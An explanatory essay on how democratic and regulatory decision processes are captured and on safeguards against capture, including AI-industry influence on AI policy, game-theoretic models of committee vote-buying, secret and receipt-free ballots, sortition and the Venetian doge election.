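# Protecting democratic decision-making from capture: lots, rotation, divided authority, vetoes and AI components

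## What does it mean to capture a decision process?

A collective decision process is captured when it is persistently steered toward a narrow interest, against the interest of the people it exists to serve. Scholars first developed the idea for regulatory agencies, the public bodies that supervise an industry, but a legislature, a city council or the membership of an online organisation can also be captured.

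Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, NISA, is a well-documented case of capture. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the utility TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found that the relationship between TEPCO and NISA had amounted to "regulatory capture". The commission defined this as a state in which oversight of the industry "effectively ceases" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2012). Japan's regulators still deliberated over safety rules and amended them, but they did so in what the commission called a "cozy relationship" with the operators, and they put the interests of their organisations ahead of public safety.

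### Capture, bribery, lobbying and votes

Much later work builds on the definition that Carpenter and Moss gave in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation is captured when it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They add that a labour union or an activist group could take the industry's place. Bagg (2021), in *Fighting Power with Power*, drops the requirement of intent and counts any public power that serves a faction at the public's expense as captured, with examples ranging from one corrupted office to apartheid. The word "steering" fits the narrower definition better because it implies intent, but Bagg's definition also covers officials who come to favour the powerful without anyone pushing them to.

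Bribery is one method of capture, and a fairly uncommon one in some countries. *State capture in transition* counts illicit payments as state capture only when they shape the rules themselves. A bribe that changes how an official applies a rule, such as a payment to avoid a traffic fine, does not count, whatever its size. But much capture is legal. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that buying regulators outright is the exception in the United States, and that unspoken exchanges through campaign contributions or later jobs are more typical. Conversely, a single bribe for a single permit is corruption but not capture, because its influence does not persist.

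Lobbying is also a method, and it can fail. It can also benefit the public, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that no capture occurs when an industry persuades policymakers to do something that does. Regulators often need knowledge that only firms have. In a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, described by Moss and Carpenter, a regulator who sincerely pursues the public interest in a complex field still makes decisions that look friendly to industry, because the regulator depends on industry for specialised information. Those decisions may serve the public better than a ban or no regulation. A record of industry-friendly decisions is therefore weak evidence of capture.

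Winning a fair vote is not in itself capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics treated the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling, as a textbook captured regulator. Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that industry did press the agency, but that voters and elected legislators had pushed it in the same direction and given it conflicting aims. The pressure from voters and legislators was ordinary politics. Carpenter and Moss therefore think that deregulation endorsed by repeated elections is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency begins by itself. But majority support does not rule out capture. They also cite James Madison, who held that a faction acting against the community's lasting interests could be a majority or a minority.

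### Whose interest, and what counts as proof

Every accusation of capture contains a claim about the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts in 17 interviews what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was less agreement on the rest, which included innovation, fairness and legal certainty. Some critics conclude that talk of capture is a disguised accusation of bad faith that distracts from the merits of a policy. A 2015 reply in Democracy Journal argued that difficulty in defining the public interest shows little more than that we live in a democracy, and is no worse here than in any other public debate. Bagg argues that people can recognise clear violations without first agreeing on a general definition. That seems right for tyranny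 or a regulator that stops inspecting reactors, but it helps much less with a slight bias in a technical rule, where the whole dispute may be over what the public interest requires.

Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities or by the methods of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a more workable standard, the intent of statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. But if an industry has captured the statute itself, an agency that carries it out faithfully will still meet this standard. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made capture a central topic in economics, drew his classic examples from state limits on truck weights and from occupational licensing, and legislatures had written most of those rules.

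What Carpenter and Moss do insist on is that the accuser commit to something. An argument that capture has occurred ought to

1. offer a model of the public interest that critics could contest and show to be mistaken;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the special interest;
3. show that the special interest acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

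Most accusations of capture fail the third requirement. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, by finding who gained and concluding that they were behind it. But nearly every policy benefits someone, so anyone using this method will almost always find a culprit. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later writers took this as a favour to established stations that wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, to keep costs down and reception good. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which long controlled entry into the US airline business, as probably the best American candidate for capture, but even there they find too little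 proof that the airlines' own actions caused the shift.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. If an industry leaves no paper trail, the third requirement goes unmet, just as it does when the industry is innocent. A failed test therefore means only that capture is unproven. They accept the risk of missing cases because they think over-diagnosis is far more common at present.

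Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define algebraically. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss from capture. The regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold η. Capture is weak if B − K − C stays above η, and strong if it falls below. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of zero, a capture loss of 15 leaves the public 25 better off than with no rule, while a loss of 50 leaves it 10 worse off. Only strong capture justifies scrapping or replacing the whole arrangement, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare.

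Deregulation may also be what the capturing firms wanted. Stigler's generation worried about incumbents who used regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think that "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, has been more common in recent decades.

### The routes in

A narrow interest can influence a decision process at several points. It can affect who is hired, because some posts in the US government have no public funding and companies can pay for them, including posts for staff with technical backgrounds. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise in an office does sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. A narrow interest can also reward people already in office. A member of the US Federal Communications Commission cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and,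 just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at Comcast, which the commission regulates. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible in this case but warn that this falls well short of proof.

Officials with no such temptation still depend on what they read. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite work finding that opponents of US Food and Drug Administration tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research without peer review and on sources with conflicts of interest. Controlling the agenda is subtler because it works by leaving things out. An AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that heavy attention to text and image generators lets policymakers overlook the use of AI in policing, war and surveillance.

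A decision process can also be captured at the execution stage, through influence over who carries out a rule. Banks have chosen their legal form to fall under the least rigorous supervisor available, which Carpenter and Moss count among the tools of corrosive capture. Whoever can change the rules may not need any of the other routes. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws no longer applied to the national banks and federal savings institutions they supervised, so the laws remained in force but covered far fewer lenders.

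As described here, none of these examples would pass the three-part test. They show how a route to capture works, but not that anyone used it successfully against the public.

### Is execution the most dangerous phase?

In *Anticapture*, Spencer Graham, writing as spengrah, tried to identify which point in a decision most needs protection. Graham was writing about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run their votes and funds through software on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common), but the framework applies to any group with shared resources. It divides every action into four phases. Someone proposes options, the group decides among them, someone executes the choice, and someone evaluates the result, which feeds the next round of proposals. When a town repairs a bridge, the repair gets onto the council's agenda, the council votes, the works department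 spends the money, and an auditor inspects the bridge. Each phase contains smaller versions of all four. For example, the works department also has to propose, decide, execute and evaluate.

Graham then distinguishes fundamental power, which is power over the resource itself, from soft power, which is the ability to influence those who have fundamental power. The people who can move the money may ignore a vote, and everyone else must stay in their favour to get anything done. When only a few people control execution, they therefore tend to gain control of the decision phase too. This is the basis for the claim that the threat of capture is greatest in execution. Graham's example is a community that calls itself a DAO and holds online polls while a handful of keyholders control the treasury, which makes the polls only advisory.

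For Graham, a sound design must share the power to execute among many members, to guard against insiders, and must prevent outsiders from stopping or altering the execution. If both conditions hold, the group can safely experiment with how it decides. Graham makes an exception for groups where every action must pass through a formal list of proposals, because control of that list is then fundamental power too.

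The exception covers more cases than it may seem to, because legislatures, agencies and most DAOs have formal proposal stages. A more basic objection is that even a group that executes its votes perfectly will deliver what one member wanted if that member wrote the only option on the ballot or supplied the only figures the others read. The software project Holochain similarly argues that a group cannot trust its own decisions if it cannot trust its channel of communication. Holochain builds communication software and has a product to promote, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. Bagg makes a similar argument from democratic theory, that those with concentrated private power use it to shape the political agenda and media narratives before anyone votes.

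The interviews by Wei and colleagues give this view some empirical support. Asked which channels of industry influence mattered in AI policy, experts named agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and the management of information in 9. They gave uneven enforcement much less attention. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the experts had almost no execution to observe. Graham is probably right about theft, since a few keyholders can quickly empty a treasury, but most capture biases decisions slowly and repeatedly, and the earlier phases look at least as vulnerable to that.

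### How AI companies influence the rules for AI

The study by Wei and colleagues is now a record of early views. They interviewed people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not believe industry had already captured US policy on such models, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Most feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

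*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar view of competition, observing that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out rivals. It sees a greater risk that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from everyone whose income AI threatens, including hospitals, lawyers, universities and media companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know how little they understand turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The two arguments are compatible, because a company may have no interest in barriers to entry but a strong interest in light rules, while a school system or a bar association may want something different.

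In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways companies gain influence into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and sponsoring research. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a pool that researchers had collected and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits and EU negotiations of 2023 to 2025. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed closely by complaints about red tape.

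That figure needs care because the articles were already about AI regulation, and the results depended heavily on how they were selected: lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own set and 3% of the Reuters set. Two people read each article independently. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. One of the largest categories covers companies that ignore or stretch existing laws on privacy, copyright or competition. This is often serious misconduct, but a company can break a rule without influencing the body that makes it. Birhane and colleagues produced a useful catalogue of methods, and say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs.

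Tran and colleagues tested a narrower idea, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's written comments before finalizing it. The team collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. If businesses were overwhelming regulators with evidence, we would expect their comments to have more citations than the others.

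Trade associations, however, typically speak for the same firms and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the citing to them. Citation rates also don't measure influence. Earlier research on US rulemaking, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. A short letter from a large employer may influence a rule without citing anything.

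Some influence would not show up in any of these counts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI and progress shared by witnesses and senators. Its theory is that the deepest power lies in shaping what people take their own interests to be. Carpenter and Moss would still want to know who set out to plant the assumptions, which may be close to impossible to establish for shared beliefs. The evidence so far shows a great deal of access and effort by AI companies, but not how much of it changed a rule against the public interest.

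### Nested safeguards

A group's governance protocol is the full set of rules by which it proposes, decides, executes, reviews and changes its decisions. A safeguard is a rule or body within the protocol meant to make capture harder, or easier to detect and reverse. Many safeguards already exist. Moss and Carpenter list judicial review, a press that informs the public, the comment procedure for new rules and the central review of costs and benefits in the US executive branch. They credit such safeguards with preventing the worst forms of capture.

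Any safeguard can itself become a target. Holochain warns that appointing a new guardian concentrates power in a new place. The usual answer is to nest safeguards in layers, so that if an inner one fails, an outer one still protects it or the process. If an agency gives in to an industry, a court can strike down the agency's rule, and if the court's expert was on the industry's payroll, a journalist can report it. Layers add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. If the agency, the expert and the newspaper all depend on one company's money, that company can capture all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

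The main types of safeguard protect against different routes to capture. Selection by lot prevents anyone from choosing the decision-makers. Rotation replaces decision-makers before favours can turn into influence. Dispersal of authority divides a decision among several bodies, so that nobody can control it by capturing just one. Vetoes can block a decision before it is carried out, and delay periods impose a fixed wait. Independent audits check the information used in a decision and the results. Protected amendment rules restrict who may change the protocol. All the other safeguards depend on these rules, because anyone who can rewrite the protocol can remove them.

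## What does it cost to buy a committee's decision?

Juries, parliaments and regulatory commissions all give a decision to several people. Part of the appeal is that several people ought to cost more to bribe than one. Economists have worked out when that is true. In their models, a "bribe" is any reward for a vote, such as cash, a campaign contribution, a later job or a new road in a legislator's district. The price depends heavily on the voting rule and on what the buyer can see, and sometimes very little on the number of members.

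### An offer that costs almost nothing

Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that a committee can be far cheaper to buy than a single official. Suppose five members vote at the same moment on a proposal that needs three votes, and each of them loses 10 if it passes, however they voted. Without interference, all five vote no. An outsider who wants the proposal passed makes each member the same promise:

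- 11 for a yes vote that proves decisive, because exactly three members voted yes;
- 0.10 for any other yes vote;
- nothing for a no vote.

Each member then has to consider what the other four might do.

| Other members voting yes | Member votes no | Member votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal fails: +0.10 |
| 2 | Proposal fails: 0 | Proposal passes: −10 + 11 = +1 |
| 3 or 4 | Proposal passes: −10 | Proposal passes: −10 + 0.10 = −9.90 |

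Voting yes is better in every row, so all five members vote yes. The proposal passes with two votes to spare, and no single vote is decisive. The outsider owes five token payments totalling 0.50, while the members lose 50 between them. A lone official facing the same loss as one member would have demanded a little over 10.

The offer works because each member's loss depends mostly on how the others vote. If three or four colleagues vote yes, the loss comes anyway and the member may as well take the token. The member could stop the proposal only if exactly two colleagues voted yes. The outsider has promised a large payment only in that case, which never arises because everyone votes yes. Dal Bó likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of people who each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because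 each member still gains by breaking the agreement. A binding agreement would help, for instance one that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties with real power over their members can partly fill this role.

The outsider would go ahead for a gain of 1, regardless of the harm to the members. Ordinary deterrents fail too. If a government warns a lone regulator that they will lose a job worth 10 for approving a bad project, a firm has to offer more than 10. But if the government threatens to dismiss a whole commission, losing the job is another harm that no member can prevent alone, so the bribe needed stays near zero.

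This rests on strong assumptions. Members must believe the promise of 11, which means believing that the outsider could pay the 33 owed if exactly three vote yes. A reputation for wealth therefore saves the outsider money, whereas in ordinary bargaining buyers prefer to look poor. The outsider must also see how each member voted, and members must care only about the outcome and the money. A member who is ashamed to vote yes will also want compensation for the shame, which the outsider will actually have to pay.

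The saving comes entirely from treating decisive votes differently. If the outsider can only offer "10 if you vote yes", the price in the example rises to 30, enough to compensate three members in full. Dal Bó concedes that intricate offers may be hard to communicate quickly and safely. This difficulty may give some protection to a committee of people who meet in a room, but it gives less to a DAO whose votes are public, because a program on the blockchain could make the promise credible by holding the 33 in advance and paying it out according to the count.

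### What unanimity changes

If the proposal needs all five votes, each yes vote is decisive whenever the other four are also yes. The outsider must then pay every member a little over 10, which raises the total price to just over 50. That covers the members' combined loss, so the outsider goes ahead only when it gains more than they lose.

A rule requiring four votes out of five would not have this effect if all five members can be bought, since five yes votes would again leave nobody decisive. If one member is incorruptible, the rule works, because the outsider needs all four of the others and must pay just over 40. Dal Bó concludes more generally that a committee with some honest members can protect itself with a supermajority rule, provided the threshold is high enough to make every corruptible vote necessary.

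Unanimity gives every member a veto, so one member can hold up a good proposal, and someone who only wants to block a decision needs to buy just one vote. Dal Bó considers a compromise in which a committee decides by majority, but its members can switch to unanimity by secret ballot after hearing the offers. In a committee of three with losses of 10 each, capture then costs about 10 if the switch needs everyone's consent, and 20 if it needs a majority. If any one member can demand the switch, capture costs 30, but every member then effectively has a veto.

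Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, begin with panels that must decide unanimously and ask how large they should be. An official appoints experts to judge a project, and its sponsor can promise them money for approving it, without knowing how easily each can be bribed. Extra experts bring no new information in this model, but they make bribery more expensive because the sponsor has more people to pay and is more likely to face someone who is hard to corrupt.

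The number of experts needed to make bribery not worth trying depends on the ratio μv/S, where v is the sponsor's gain, S is the largest benefit or harm the project could bring, and μ is the average weight that experts give to a bribe relative to the public good. If the ratio is 9 and all experts are equally corruptible, nine are needed. If corruptibility varies widely (in the paper's example, it follows an exponential distribution), the number falls to the square root of the ratio, so three are enough.

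Threats undo part of this protection. A sponsor who bribes a unanimous panel must pay every member when the project passes, but a sponsor who threatens them neither pays nor has to carry out the threats. Name-Correa and Yildirim therefore expect committees exposed to threats to need more members or physical protection, such as isolating jurors during a trial.

### When a rival can buy the votes back

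*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) adds a second, opposing buyer, who sees the first buyer's offers and then gets a last chance to break up the majority. Members in this model care about how they themselves vote and not about the result, so the decisive-vote trick does not work on them.

In a simple case, five committee members are indifferent between yes and no, and a proposal needs three yes votes to pass. A buyer who wants it to pass pays m members an amount b each, and a rival with a budget of W wants it to fail. The rival can win over the unpaid members for almost nothing, but to leave no more than two yes votes it must also win over m − 2 of the paid members, at a price of b apiece. The buyer is safe once (m − 2)b reaches W, so the lowest safe payment is b = W/(m − 2) per member, for a total of mW/(m − 2).

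| Members paid | Members the rival must win back | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | W | 3W |
| 4 | 2 | W/2 | 2W |
| 5 | 3 | W/3 | 5W/3 |

Buying a bare majority is the most expensive way to win. The rival can spend its whole budget on one member, so the buyer must pay all three enough to turn down that offer. Each additional member the buyer pays forces the rival to win over one more, which lets the buyer pay each of the others less. The buyer pays them all the same amount because the rival would target whoever was cheapest.

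Opposition among the members limits how many it makes sense to pay. If each member dislikes the proposal enough to want an extra v for voting yes, paying four is cheaper than paying three only when v is below W, and paying five is cheaper than paying four only when v is below W/3. With W at 12 and v at 10, paying three members costs 66 in total, paying four costs 64, and paying five costs 70. Groseclose and Snyder concluded that bare majorities should be rare. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (2000), Banks found an error in their condition for when bare majorities occur. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result by also assuming that the winner does not pay every member of the coalition.

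Competition raises the price steeply. Five indifferent members would cost a buyer almost nothing without a rival, but at least 5W/3 with one. The rival need not spend anything, because a buyer who secures the coalition has paid enough to make a counteroffer not worthwhile. But this protection depends on the rival's budget. Dal Bó observes that a regulated firm is usually better placed to lobby a regulator than its consumers are, and if the people who stand to lose are scattered or unaware, W is close to zero. Nor does a rich rival ensure that the decision serves the public interest, since it goes to whichever side can afford it.

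Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the model with 162 students in Zurich, who played the two lobbies while a computer played the seven legislators. Four votes were enough to win. When the lobby that moved first won, it had an average of 4.8 to 6.6 votes, depending on the scenario, so it did buy, or at least keep, more support than it needed. The students were worse at calculating what to offer. In one scenario, where winning was expensive but still profitable, the theory predicted that the first lobby would pay six legislators and always win. About a third of the students in that position offered nothing, and the first lobby won 49% of the time.

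The same experiment tested the assumption that one side always moves last. The economists Grossman and Helpman had called this artificial, since nothing stops both groups from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder justified it by arguing that the side defending the status quo can naturally wait and react. When Fehrler and Schneider had both lobbies bid at the same time, the theory predicted behaviour less well, though the students still tended to buy larger coalitions when legislators' opposition was weaker.

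### Larger committees and higher thresholds

Dal Bó assumed that everyone knows how much each member stands to lose. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) assumed that only the member knows this. They also limited the buyer to a public offer of money for a yes vote, which could not depend on whether the vote was decisive. In their model, the buyer wants certainty that the proposal will pass, and where several outcomes are possible, the members settle on the one that is worst for the buyer.

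Even so, a decision costs less to buy when members are unsure whether their votes will matter. Suppose a committee of three needs two votes, and each member's loss from the decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the buyer pays only two members, each knows that their vote is needed. Either might lose nearly 10, so the buyer must offer each of them 10, or 20 in total. If the buyer pays all three, each member's vote matters only if exactly one of the other two accepts. When members accept if their loss is below a fraction v of the maximum, the probability of this is 2v(1 − v), and a member right at the cutoff expects to lose 10 × v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes. This expected loss peaks at about 2.96, when v is two-thirds. Any higher offer persuades everybody, so the whole committee costs about 8.90, less than half the price of two members. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove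 that, in general, the buyer does best to pay either everyone or at least roughly one and a half times as many members as the rule requires.

Their formula for losses between 0 and 10 gives these prices when everyone votes at once and receives the same offer:

| Votes required | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 16.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 15.0 |
| 5 of 5 | 50 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 |

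Doubling both the committee and the threshold, from three of five to six of ten, raises the price of capture by about 45%. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, under any rule short of unanimity, increasing size and threshold in proportion raises the price less than proportionally, because each member is less likely to be decisive in a bigger group. Under unanimity, doubling the committee exactly doubles the price. Raising the threshold alone makes capture more expensive whenever the rule already requires more than half the votes. On these figures, requiring one more vote in a committee of five raises the price slightly more than doubling both the committee and the threshold.

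The price also depends on whether members vote in turn or all at once. In a roll call, where members hear the earlier votes, those who go first can take the money and leave it to later colleagues to reject the proposal. With the same losses and a three-fifths threshold, buying a five-member committee costs 16.7 in a roll call, more than under simultaneous voting. But the roll-call price never passes 25, however large the committee, while the simultaneous price keeps rising, so large assemblies are cheaper to buy when they vote one by one.

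Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, found that larger bodies are harder to buy when only one group is bidding but can be easier to buy when groups compete. In Groseclose and Snyder's simple case, with a rival buyer and indifferent members, size has little effect on the cost. Buying all of a five-member committee costs 1.67W, and buying all of a 101-member assembly costs 1.98W.

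### What a second chamber adds

Splitting a body in two raises the price of its decision more than enlarging it does, at least when a rival is waiting to bid against the buyer. If a proposal must pass two chambers, the rival can defeat it by breaking the majority in either one, so the buyer has to make both safe against the rival's full budget W. Two chambers of five indifferent members cost 5W/3 each, or 3.33W in total. The same ten people in a single chamber that needs six votes would cost 2W. *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) also used a vote-buying model and found that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to set up further internal hurdles.

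A second chamber adds almost no protection against a lone buyer who makes decisive-vote offers. The buyer makes the same offer in both chambers, both pass the proposal with votes to spare, and the buyer makes two rounds of token payments instead of one. A second chamber starts to matter once some members are honest, because each extra body that must approve a proposal has the same effect as a higher voting threshold. Dal Bó cites an estimate by the economist Gordon Tullock that the two chambers of the US Congress and the presidential veto together amount to a threshold of about 60%.

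A second chamber makes it easier to block a law, because capturing either chamber is enough. As with unanimity, this favours firms that mainly want rules to stay weak. Testa adds in *Bicameralism* that disagreement between chambers often ends in gridlock, and that pressure groups can slip favourable provisions through when the chambers lack time to examine them.

### Secret or public votes

The decisive-vote offer fails if the outsider cannot see how each member voted. Under a secret ballot, the outsider can pay only on the result, and must promise a little over 10 to three of the five members if the proposal passes. This raises the price from 0.50 to just over 30. That is less than the members' combined loss of 50, so an outsider who stands to gain 35 would still buy the decision.

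A secret ballot protects some voters from bribery better than others. Vardy and Morgan (2006), in *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts*, found that votes are cheap when the buyer can pay for what the voter cares about, whether that is the vote itself or the outcome, and extremely expensive otherwise. A voter who treats the vote as a matter of conscience wants compensation for casting it. Under a secret ballot the buyer can pay only for the result, which that voter can hardly affect, so the voter is well protected. Voters who care mainly about the outcome are less protected. Vardy and Morgan also found that buying votes is cheapest, or even free, when payments can depend on both individual votes and the overall vote share.

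The drawback of secret voting is that the public can't tell which members sold their votes. Dal Bó models this with a penalty A, the value of the seat a member loses if constituents replace them. Suppose a committee has three members, each of whom loses 10 if a bad proposal passes. If it passes under secret voting, constituents know only that a majority must have sold their votes, so they replace all three members, and the buyer has to pay two members 10 + A each. Under public voting, only the members who voted yes lose their seats. The buyer can then either use decisive-vote offers to avoid paying for the 10 and pay all three members A each, for a total of 3A, or pay two members 10 + A each, whichever is cheaper.

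If A is 2, a public vote costs the buyer 6 and a secret one 24. If A is 30, both cost 80. Secrecy protects better when A is below 20. Above that, the two cost the same to buy, but public voting has the advantage that constituents can dismiss corrupt members and keep honest ones, so honest members accumulate over several elections.

This gives a reason for the usual practice of keeping citizens' ballots secret and legislators' votes generally public. Citizens in a general election represent nobody else and have no seat to lose, while legislators answer to constituents. The case for public votes depends on constituents being able to recognise a bad vote. If they are badly informed, they may punish the members who voted well, and public voting then helps the buyer. Dal Bó applied the same reasoning to central banks, where pressure from a member's home region or country is usually unwelcome.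 When he wrote, the European Central Bank kept its votes secret and the Bank of England published them.

Public voting has another weakness, which governments are best placed to exploit. A government can offer constituents public works in their district if their representative supports a bill. Because the voters also gain from the deal, they no longer punish the representative for that vote.

Name-Correa and Yildirim suggest ways to keep some accountability without revealing everything to a sponsor who wants to buy the decision. An institution can hide who sits on a panel, as academic journals do with reviewers, so that the sponsor has to spread bribes over everyone who might be on it. It can also require anyone who votes to approve to write a laborious justification, which raises the bribe needed for that vote and leaves a record.

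### Voting without a receipt

These models require a ballot so secret that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. A voter who photographs a marked ballot paper can give a buyer that proof. Polling stations guard against such proof with private booths, identical papers and rules against ballots with identifying marks.

Electronic voting makes the problem harder, because voters reasonably want evidence that the system recorded their choice, and a buyer could use the same evidence as a receipt. Typically the voter's device encrypts the choice by combining it with a random number. A voter who knows the number can give it to a buyer, who repeats the calculation to confirm the vote. In one family of receipt-free systems, a separate operator adds more randomness that the voter never learns. The operator then proves to the voter that the vote is unchanged, but a buyer can't trust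 the proof because the voter could have forged it.

Other systems let people vote repeatedly and count only the last vote, as Estonia does in its internet elections. A buyer can watch someone vote and still not know whether that vote will be counted. This protection fails if the buyer stays with the voter until voting closes.

Receipt-free voting removes payments that depend on how a person voted, but not payments that depend on the result, so an outsider could still buy the five-member committee for a little over 30. It also creates a new target, because an operator who knows the hidden randomness, or which vote was last, could sell that knowledge. Designers often divide the operator's job among several organisations so that a buyer would have to corrupt more than one.

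## Does choosing decision-makers by lot protect against capture?

In economists' models of vote-buying, the buyer knows who will vote. Selection by lot, also called sortition, fills seats at random from a defined pool of people, so the buyer can't know this until late in the process. Before the draw, a company has no candidate to fund and no minister to lobby for a friendly appointment. It can still bribe or threaten the members afterwards, so selection by lot protects best when members serve briefly or their names stay secret.

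Bagg points out in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that companies also have fewer ways to influence people without political careers. Officials may hope for a later job in the industry they oversee, but a bus driver who serves on a panel for two weeks usually doesn't. A company could still use bribes or threats, but Bagg thinks the authorities can police these more easily than career incentives.

The philosopher Peter Stone, whom Bagg cites, argues that any method that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones. A lottery excludes both, so it can't favour well-connected people, but it can't favour honest or competent people either.

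Modern supporters of sortition usually like it because a random group resembles the population. According to Oliver Dowlen's history of the practice, on which Bagg relies, the Athenians first chose officials by lot for a different reason, to make it hard for anyone to place followers in office and build up power. The Italian republics of the late Middle Ages used lots to stop any one faction from manipulating elections. Most historical lotteries drew from a fairly small pool, so they could protect members of a ruling class from one another without giving outsiders any share in power.

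Lots did not always produce a fair balance, even among insiders. In 1528 Genoa reorganised its nobility into 28 groups and adopted an elaborate mix of votes and lots that was supposed to give the groups equal representation. Molinari, in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated the procedure with data on the nobles of the time and found it heavily biased.

### How Venice chose its doge

From 1268 to 1797 Venice used a ten-round process to elect its head of state, the doge. The electorate consisted of the members of the Great Council aged 30 or over, who numbered 480 in 1268.

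| Round | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lots reduced the electorate to 30 |
| 2 | Lots reduced the 30 to 9 |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | Lots reduced the 40 to 12 |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | Lots reduced the 25 to 9 |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 8 | Lots reduced the 45 to 11 |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
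| 10 | The 41 elected the doge with at least 25 approvals |

In Venice, no two members of a family could sit in the same group of electors. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) describes several further measures against fraud and bribery, including sequestering the voters.

The lots stopped a briber from predicting who would sit in the final group, and the elections let the electors' preferences count. One round of each could have done both, so in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) asked what the other rounds added. They modelled an electorate split into two fixed factions and calculated each side's chances if the procedure had stopped earlier. Every extra pair of rounds improved the minority's chance of winning, but by less each time, and they expected little change beyond ten.

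The high approval thresholds also gave minorities some bargaining power. If each faction held at least three of the nine seats in round 3, neither could reach the required seven approvals alone, so they had to negotiate. With 480 electors, a minority of 138 (about 29%) was more likely than not to win enough seats to force negotiation at some stage.

Choosing Venice's doge partly by lot gave mixed protection against corruption. By Mowbray and Gollmann's formula, a vote-buyer who controls 30% of a large electorate gets the doge they want about 19% of the time, but would have no chance in a simple majority vote. A vote-buyer who controls 60% wins about 67% of the time, instead of always. The procedure therefore suits a state where one dominant faction is a greater danger than several small ones.

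Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann attribute this mainly to an earlier reform. In the 11th century, Venice stopped letting doges appoint a co-regent, who was in effect the next doge. No single family took control of the office after 1268, but the candidates came from an oligarchy throughout. Of the 75 later doges, 70 came from families that had a seat on the Great Council in 1297.

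### The odds of drawing a captured panel

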